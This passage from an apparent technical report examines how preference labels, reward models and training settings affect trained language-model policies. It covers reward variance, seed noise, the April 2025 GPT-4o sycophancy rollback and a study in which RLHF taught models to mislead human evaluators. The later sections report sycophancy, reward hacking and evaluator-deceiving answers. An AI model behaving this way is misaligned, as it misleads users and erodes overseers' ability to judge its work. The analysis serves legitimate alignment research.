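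The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. In the closest comparison, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu and from Llama Instruct on the same labels, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Tulu version scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it reached 60.4. Two Llama versions scored about 72 on the benchmark, but their policies reached only 54.5 and 55.8. Anyone who judged the labels by the Llama versions' policies would have thought the labels nearly worthless.

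Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out less closely related model families because reward models that split text into different tokens are harder to use with this policy. They repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but the gap remained.

### How a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

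Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory of why accuracy is not enough. It centres on reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a policy is likely to write. For one prompt, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Unlike accuracy, variance depends on how far apart the scores are, and on how often the policy writes each response.

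When the reward variance is low, training has almost nothing to reinforce, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. The same happens when every response to a hard maths problem earns the same reward. Developers already use this principle to choose prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves, or that favour prompts with high reward variance.

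Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. A is correct and clear, B is vague, and C is wrong, so the true order is A, B, C. In a simplified model, each response has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Leaving out the penalty for straying from the starting policy, training changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big),$$

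where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the policy's responses. The table compares two reward models that both score responses from 0 to 1:

| Response | How often the policy writes it | Score from model 1 | Change in logit | Score from model 2 | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 1.00 | +0.01 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| B | 50% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| C | 1% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

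Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 wrongly scores C above B, so its accuracy is two-thirds. But almost all of model 1's reward range separates C from the other two responses, and the policy hardly ever writes C. Model 1's reward variance is only 0.01, against 0.25 for model 2. At the start of training, the log-odds of A over B therefore rise about 50 times as fast with model 2. Model 2's error does little harm because C is rare and still scores below A.

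Razin and colleagues prove three general results. The first is that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

The second result is that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. There is also a very inaccurate one that does it quickly, provided the policy already writes a good enough response fairly often. If there are $n$ possible responses, the inaccurate model only needs to correctly rank the pairs that include the good response, which make up $2/n$ of all pairs. That share is two-thirds with three responses, as in the example, and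 0.2% with a thousand.

Third, the best reward model depends on the policy. If the policy in the example wrote C half the time and B 1% of the time, model 1 would have a variance of 0.25 and model 2 a variance of 0.07. Model 1 would give the stronger signal, although neither reward model had changed.

These proofs simplify real training. The second and third treat each response separately, as the example does, whereas a language model that learns to write one response also becomes more likely to write similar ones. All three assume very small training steps and an exact average over every possible response, while real training estimates that average from a few samples. The theory also covers how fast the policy improves rather than how good it finally becomes. Over a longer run, an inaccurate reward model is more likely to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher scores without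 getting better.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number increases their variance, but it also magnifies the random error in the estimated average. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change the pattern.

### Correct labels on the wrong responses

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used them to label all the training pairs. Every label was therefore correct by that standard. The pairs came in different proportions from the policy's own responses and from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The researchers also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them:

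| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models did better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the imperfect models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

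After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow. They note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with the gain.

The result matters for buyers because all five ordinary training sets had equally correct labels and differed only in their responses. A test on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would have favoured the reward model trained entirely on that dataset, but reward models that were accurate on those pairs and inaccurate on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

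A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Different policies gained the most true reward from different reward models. Training with the highest-variance reward model always produced the largest gain in the reward model's own score, but that model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward, so low accuracy can limit the true gain just as low variance can.

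Some of a reward model's errors may help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a case in which the best response earns a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, a policy trained on the true reward shifts towards that response and stays there for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 lets the policy move straight to the best one. Model 2's low score for B in the three-response example works in a similar way.

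Shang and colleagues used this idea to build a measure of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Tests that predict more

Other researchers have had more success testing something closer to what the policy will learn. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. But when the researchers used each one to train the same policy, Qwen3-14B improved the policy's performance, while RRM-32B made it collapse even as the reward kept rising.

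The difference was in their reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The better response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points. A reward model that prefers it because of the bullet points gives the correct label, but a policy trained on its choices may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

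Lai and colleagues therefore calculated a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the reward model makes the right choice for the right reason. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' average performance, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

The contrast is less certain than these numbers suggest, because they appear to rest on seven reward models, four of which the researchers trained themselves, and one failure strongly affects them. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, although it agreed well with people on a sample of 53 cases. The fidelity score seems to have detected a failure that accuracy missed, but seven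 models are too few to show how much better it predicts results in general.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem with length. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much steadier and the trained policy was better. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not always produce policies that did better on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot responses.

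The subject of the test matters too. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same starting policy as in the RewardBench 2 experiment. They measured the policies on three tests of cultural knowledge and compared the results with the reward models' scores on two benchmarks. Their own, CARB, covers the common knowledge, values, safety and language of ten cultures. The other, M-RewardBench, is a translation of the general-purpose RewardBench.

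CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, and M-RewardBench scores for less than 10%. This is unsurprising, because CARB and the tests of the policies both cover culture, while M-RewardBench is a general benchmark. Some of the agreement may also arise because GPT-4o helped to prepare CARB and graded the policies on two of the three tests. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy can be informative about a policy's performance when the benchmark tests the skill that the policy will need. A buyer who used M-RewardBench to check labels about local customs would have learned little about how those labels affect a policy.

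### What the policy's score can say about the labels

Information about the labels is lost when the reward model is trained on them and again when the policy is trained using the reward model. The policy isn't trained directly on the labels, so if everything else stays fixed, its score can contain no more information about them than the reward model does, and it usually contains less.

The same labels can produce quite different reward models. Six of the nine matched models in the RewardBench 2 experiment learned from the same preference data, but their scores ranged from 49.8 to 60.0 because of differences in training. A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong thing from correct labels and still score well on its test. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots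 on labels taken from the true reward. The reward models were 93% to 98% accurate on new pairs, yet all three robots did much worse than robots trained on the true reward. One robot was supposed to feed a person. In most of the training clips the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head.

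At the second step, different reward models can produce nearly the same policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection but only 0.61 with those of PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

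In the RewardBench 2 experiment, Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and others on the same pairs plus 80,000 from a curated collection. With the same starting model, learning rate and number of passes, two runs without the extra pairs scored 58.9 and 60.0 on the benchmark, and adding the pairs raised the score to 68.0. The policies trained with these reward models scored 60.3 and 59.5 without the extra pairs and 60.4 with them. A buyer who looked only at the policy scores would have had no good reason to buy the extra data, although it had made the reward model clearly more accurate.

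## The same data judged differently when the training settings change

Teams usually compare two datasets by training one model on each with the same settings, so that only the data differ. But the best settings depend on the data, so the comparison may favour whichever dataset happens to suit the chosen settings. Slightly different settings may favour the other one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed this for pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns. This text has no human labels of the kind discussed so far, so the results are only indirect evidence about labels.

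### Why equal settings are not a fair test

At AI companies, one team often chooses the data and another trains the final model. Full-size runs on every candidate dataset would take too much compute, so the data team trains a small trial model on each, with identical settings. The training team then tunes the settings for the dataset that did best. Wang and colleagues argue that the data team should look for the dataset that gives the best model after tuning, and that trials at fixed settings may not find it.

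Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and separately on a variant with stricter limits on repetitive documents. They used two similar learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model, and both were close to the best. At the lower rate, the model trained on the original collection predicted held-out text better and had a higher average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the model trained on the stricter variant did better on both measures.

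A single training step shows how this can happen. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

$$-\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 b,$$

where $a$ measures how well the direction of the step suits the held-out text, and $b$ how sharply the loss curves along that direction. The first term is the benefit of the step and the second is the cost of overshooting. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 4 for dataset X, while $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 1.6 for dataset Y:

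| Learning rate | Fall in loss with X | Fall in loss with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.052 |
| 0.25 (best for X) | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 0.375 (best for Y) | 0.094 | 0.113 |

X is the better dataset, because its best result beats Y's best result. A team that tested both at 0.375 would still choose Y.

### Why lower learning rates made small trials more reliable

Wang and colleagues then compared 23 data recipes, which mixed sources in different proportions or filtered web text in different ways. They ranked the recipes with three small models of 70 to 125 million parameters. To get the correct ranking, they used models of up to 1 billion parameters and tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

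The rank correlation between the small trials and the tuned larger models was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three small models with rates below 0.0001. Choosing a recipe from the trials at standard learning rates could raise the larger model's loss by more than 0.25.

At a low learning rate, the squared term in the formula almost disappears, so overshooting no longer affects the ranking. Rankings also varied less from seed to seed at low rates. But the formula does not guarantee that a low rate finds the best dataset. If $b$ were 8 for dataset X, Y would be better after tuning, but a test at a learning rate of 0.1 would still rank X higher. The support for low rates therefore comes mainly from the experiments, along with a proof for a simplified type of network.

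One group of recipes mixed web text that an automatic filter had rated higher or lower in quality. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% higher-rated text looked best. After tuning, the mixture with 50% was the best of the six, and the 70% mixture was clearly worse. A buyer who relied on either the filter's ratings or the trial at the high learning rate would have been misled.

### What carries over to human labels

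The settings in preference training also interact with the data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) cites earlier work showing that DPO is sensitive both to the training data and to the combination of learning rate and β. Some researchers still compare preference datasets at fixed settings, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) does to enable "a fair comparison". Wang and colleagues question this practice. Geng and colleagues instead tuned both settings when they compared 21 preference datasets, choosing from three learning rates and two values of β.

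Fixed training settings can give a company's current label supplier an advantage. If the company tuned its settings on that supplier's labels, a model trained on a new supplier's labels using the same settings may perform worse, even if the new labels are more accurate.

The remedy of a very low learning rate may not carry over to preference training. Wang and colleagues tested it on models that learned from scratch in a single pass through the text, and they ranked datasets mainly by loss. A policy in preference training is already capable and would hardly change at a very low rate, so any difference in win rate might be too small to measure. Tuning the training settings separately for each set of labels, with the same number of attempts for each, is safer.

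### The same labellers with two training methods

The choice of method can matter as much as the settings. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied labellers who make mistakes both when writing example answers (demonstrations) and when comparing responses. A developer normally trains the model to imitate the demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then uses the comparisons for DPO.

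In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable labeller. The researchers trained one copy on correct answers and had it write demonstrations for new prompts. They trained another copy to choose the better of two responses. They then trained a larger model on these demonstrations and choices. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The labellers had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the larger models had 7 or 70 billion.

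In all four combinations of task and models, supervised fine-tuning made the larger model more accurate than the labeller it imitated, but less accurate than when it learned from correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing. In one of the mathematics experiments, accuracy stayed between about 35% and 39% over six rounds of further training. DPO did improve the same model when the researchers supplied perfect comparisons instead.

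Ye and colleagues found another use for the judgement of the labeller who had made the unreliable comparisons. They split the demonstrations into two halves, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half. The labeller compared the new answers with the old ones. They then replaced up to 15% of the demonstrations with new answers that the labeller preferred, trained a new model on the result, and repeated the process.

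This method, iterative label refinement, beat DPO in all four combinations. When the researchers replaced demonstrations without asking the labeller, the model got worse. So the labeller's choices contained useful information, even though training on them with DPO had not improved the model's score.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β. With perfect comparisons, a low β worked best because it let the model change a great deal. With unreliable comparisons, a low β led the model to learn the labeller's mistakes, and only a narrow range of higher values gave any improvement. But a high β also prevented the large changes that the model needed to unlearn errors from the demonstrations. A buyer who compared a careful supplier with a careless one at a high β might therefore see little difference between them, while a low β would reveal a large one. (Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising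 β did not generally help against wrong labels, but they used random errors and errors on close pairs, whereas a small model's errors are more systematic.)

The researchers compared the methods again with workers under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Both methods received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds, and GPT-4o judged the trained models. Refinement again did better. The researchers also reused the DPO comparisons to train at several values of β. With low values the model improved quickly and then levelled off, while with high values it improved slowly. The comparisons were the same each time, so only the settings can explain the difference.

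The comparison between the two methods is less controlled because the labeller judged different kinds of pairs. For DPO, the labeller compared two responses from the current model, but for refinement the labeller compared an existing demonstration with a new answer. The refinement pairs may have been easier to judge or more informative, which Ye and colleagues could have tested by giving DPO the same pairs. They also used only DPO, so the result may not hold for PPO with a separate reward model. The "correct" database queries came from BIRD, the dataset in which Zhu and Kang later found errors in 62% of a sample.

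Some of the differences are also small. The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so scores between 35% and 39% each have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The agreement across four combinations is stronger evidence than the gap in any one of them.

### How many questions a small difference takes

A standard error is the typical distance between a model's measured score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions that are simply right or wrong:

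$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions. For a model that gets 60% of 500 questions right, it comes to 2.2 points. The errors of two independent results combine, so the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or 3.1 points. Two equally good models would differ by more than 6 points about once in 20 comparisons.

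Planning a test also requires a choice of power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. If $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $V$ the variance of the difference on a single question, the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 allows a false alarm in 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Two independent results at 60% have a $V$ of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A buyer then needs about 9,400 questions for each model to detect a 2-point difference. With 500 questions, the smallest difference the buyer could detect this reliably is almost 9 points.

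Comparing the two models question by question on the same test reduces this number. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference, and $V$ is roughly their share of the test. At this level of accuracy, two models whose successes were unrelated would split this way on 48% of questions, but real models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that $V$ was usually close to $p(1-p)$, or 0.24 here. That halves the number of questions needed to about 4,700. Two copies of one model trained on different labels may be even more alike. If they split on only 10% of questions, about 2,000 would be enough.

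Averaging several answers to each question helps further, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly another time. Sida Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

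However, repeating a test cannot show how the models would do on other questions. If one model stays ahead of another each time they are tested during training, that only shows the lead is stable on that set of questions. Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not.

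Small tests are especially unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that fixed models' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the evaluation seed changed, with the largest variation on contests of 30 and 40 problems. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) describes a 36-sample test whose model rankings changed when he expanded it to 500 samples.

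### How many training runs it takes

These calculations compare two particular models, whereas a buyer wants to compare two sets of labels. Extra test questions do nothing to reduce the variation between seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs needed for each dataset is about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 16 runs per dataset, or 32 in all.

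Recent measurements fall on both sides of that figure. Averages over several tests are fairly steady. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across three reinforcement learning runs per method, for an average of 14 benchmarks. The standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points for six mathematics tests in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and 0.4 to 0.7 for five benchmarks in *QLPO* (2026). *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 1.6 points on individual tests of research agents.

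Results from fine-tuning on examples can vary much more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) over five seeds for its least stable task. The three Greek-language runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a standard deviation of 4.4. Part of that variation came from formatting, since the weakest of the three models left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions.

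| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per dataset to detect 1 point | Runs per dataset to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 |
| 1.6 points | 40 | 10 |
| 4.4 points | 304 | 76 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic because they are valid only if the buyer already knows the standard deviation, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation for their own three runs could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. By the same reasoning, if three runs give a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could be about 3.

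Large variation between seeds can also hide a real benefit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples whose reasoning structure scored highest, and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0. With a standard deviation of 4.4 between seeds, this result could have occurred even if careful selection raised the average score by several points.

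Using the same seeds for both datasets may reduce the number of runs needed, but not reliably. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, one method beat another by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds with the smaller model, and the gain varied much less than the scores. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, the gains were 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points, and varied more than the scores. Shared seeds should help most when two suppliers label the same prompts, because both runs can then use the examples in the same order.

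Researchers can gauge this variation with less compute by looking at how much the score moves near the end of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing only the initial random values in ten of them and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints, or saved versions, of one run. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points. A buyer who compared single checkpoints could see a difference of that size even if the data were the same.

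Some tests give much steadier scores than others. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues found that the standard deviation of scores across late checkpoints was 0.3% of the average score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but 8.9% on MATH-500. Tests with more questions were not always steadier. Scores on a set of about 30,000 machine-generated questions varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler science test.

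Averaging the last few checkpoints removed some of this noise. It raised the share of dataset pairs that small and larger models ranked in the same order from 68.9% to 71.3%, based on average performance across 30 tasks. But the larger models in that comparison used the same settings for every dataset, so Wang and colleagues would question whether the small models should be expected to match the larger models' ranking.

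Tuning makes a comparison between datasets fairer, but it can introduce bias if the datasets get different numbers of attempts. Suppose all the settings are equally good and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of six runs will then score 1.3 points above the mean, and the best of two will score 0.6 points above it. A supplier whose labels got six attempts would appear about 0.7 points better than one whose labels got two, even if the labels were identical.

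## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results from a misleading signal

More test questions and training runs reduce random error, but they cannot correct a bias that the evaluators share with the labellers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, based partly on users' approval. It also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. The update did well in most of the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

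### What OpenAI changed, tested and withdrew

OpenAI explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations.

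Before the release, the model generally did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions.

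The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called the poster's deliberately absurd business idea genius and worth a $30,000 investment. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

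### What is known about the cause

OpenAI is the only public source for the new signal, the good test results and the testers' doubts, but it was in a position to know and had little reason to invent an embarrassing story. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

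Neither post reports a training run that left out only the thumbs data. Without one, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the users' labels, how much from the weight OpenAI gave them, and how much from the other changes.

The change in weight alone could have made the model flatter users more. Suppose that the primary signal takes 1 point off a response for flattery, while the users' signal adds 1.5 points. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.25 points. If its share falls to 50%, flattery raises the total by 0.25 points, and the model will learn to flatter even though every label is the same as before.

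The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also have accurately recorded what users liked. A thumbs-up from someone who enjoyed being flattered is a mistake only if the label was meant to record whether the response followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Users would not have fixed that kind of mistake by clicking more carefully.

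### How a shared bias raises the score

OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of flattery, such a test will favour a model that has learned to flatter from other users' thumbs. (In 2019, the labellers who rewarded OpenAI's summarisation models for copying also gave them their final marks.)

Suppose evaluators mark responses out of 100 and unknowingly add $b$ points when a response agrees with the user. If $q$ is the average quality and $a$ the share of responses that agree, training changes the average mark by

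$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta q + b\,\Delta a.$$

If bias adds 10 points to the score of each response that agrees with the user, a model that becomes 3 points worse but agrees in 60% of its responses instead of 20% will score 1 point higher on average.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a bias gets from the labels into the policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its responses. For the ideal policy under a given reward model, that share changes by

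$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree, $m_0$ the average over responses that correct the user, and $Z$ the average over all responses. As before, $r$ is the reward and a lower β lets the policy move further from its starting point. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change also depends on the starting model, and is close to zero if that model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

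A majority of labels in favour of agreement may not produce this effect. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41 in favour of agreement in each of the nine comparisons and 4.6 against it in the tenth, so the average is slightly against agreement. A few lopsided comparisons can therefore outweigh many close ones, at least while β is high enough for the average gap to decide the direction.

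Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. This supports the second half of their account, that reward affects behaviour, but they did not trace the reward models' preferences back to particular labellers.

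They also conjecture that people who label responses to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models than independent labellers do, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users labelling responses to their own prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by having both groups label the same responses.

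### Why held-out labels look reassuring

Developers commonly test a reward model on labels kept out of its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that this test cannot reveal a bias if the same group of people produced both sets of labels. Their concern is that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort.

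In their example, strained labellers produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. If the two responses are equally good, the comforting one wins 53% of all labels instead of 50%. A reward model that fits these labels will score the comforting response 0.12 points higher. The comforting response also wins 53% of held-out labels from the same people, so the biased reward model appears perfectly calibrated. A reward model that correctly rated the two responses as equal would look slightly worse on those held-out labels.

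Training can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. With a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting response by 3.3. A policy that gave it half the time would then give it 77% of the time.

Collecting more labels does not remove the shift. It may not make the estimate much more precise either, because people who work for the same vendor under the same conditions tend to make similar errors. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling.

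The argument about held-out labels is sound for any bias that both sets of labels share, including a preference for flattery. The central hypothesis about strained labellers remains untested. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers screen harmful material, and little comes from preference labelling. In the version of 30 September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk only plan a pilot study, which would compare three stages of the Tulu 3 8B model to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a positive result would not show that strain had any effect. To show that, researchers would need companies' records of who labelled what and when, or an experiment that varied the working conditions.

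Replacing human labellers with a model can pass a bias on instead of removing it. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so any bias it had toward comforting responses could have carried over into those ratings.

### A controlled experiment with wrong answers

The year before the GPT-4o update, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people's approval of a model's answers could rise without the answers improving. The study used two tasks with known solutions. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program.

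The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For QuALITY, they used two reward models in separate runs. The general one was trained on preferences from ChatBotArena, a public website where users compare chatbots. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments like those the model had to write. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

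In the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had been trained with RLHF, and earned more for correct decisions.

| Setting | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF |
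|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the first setting. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF.

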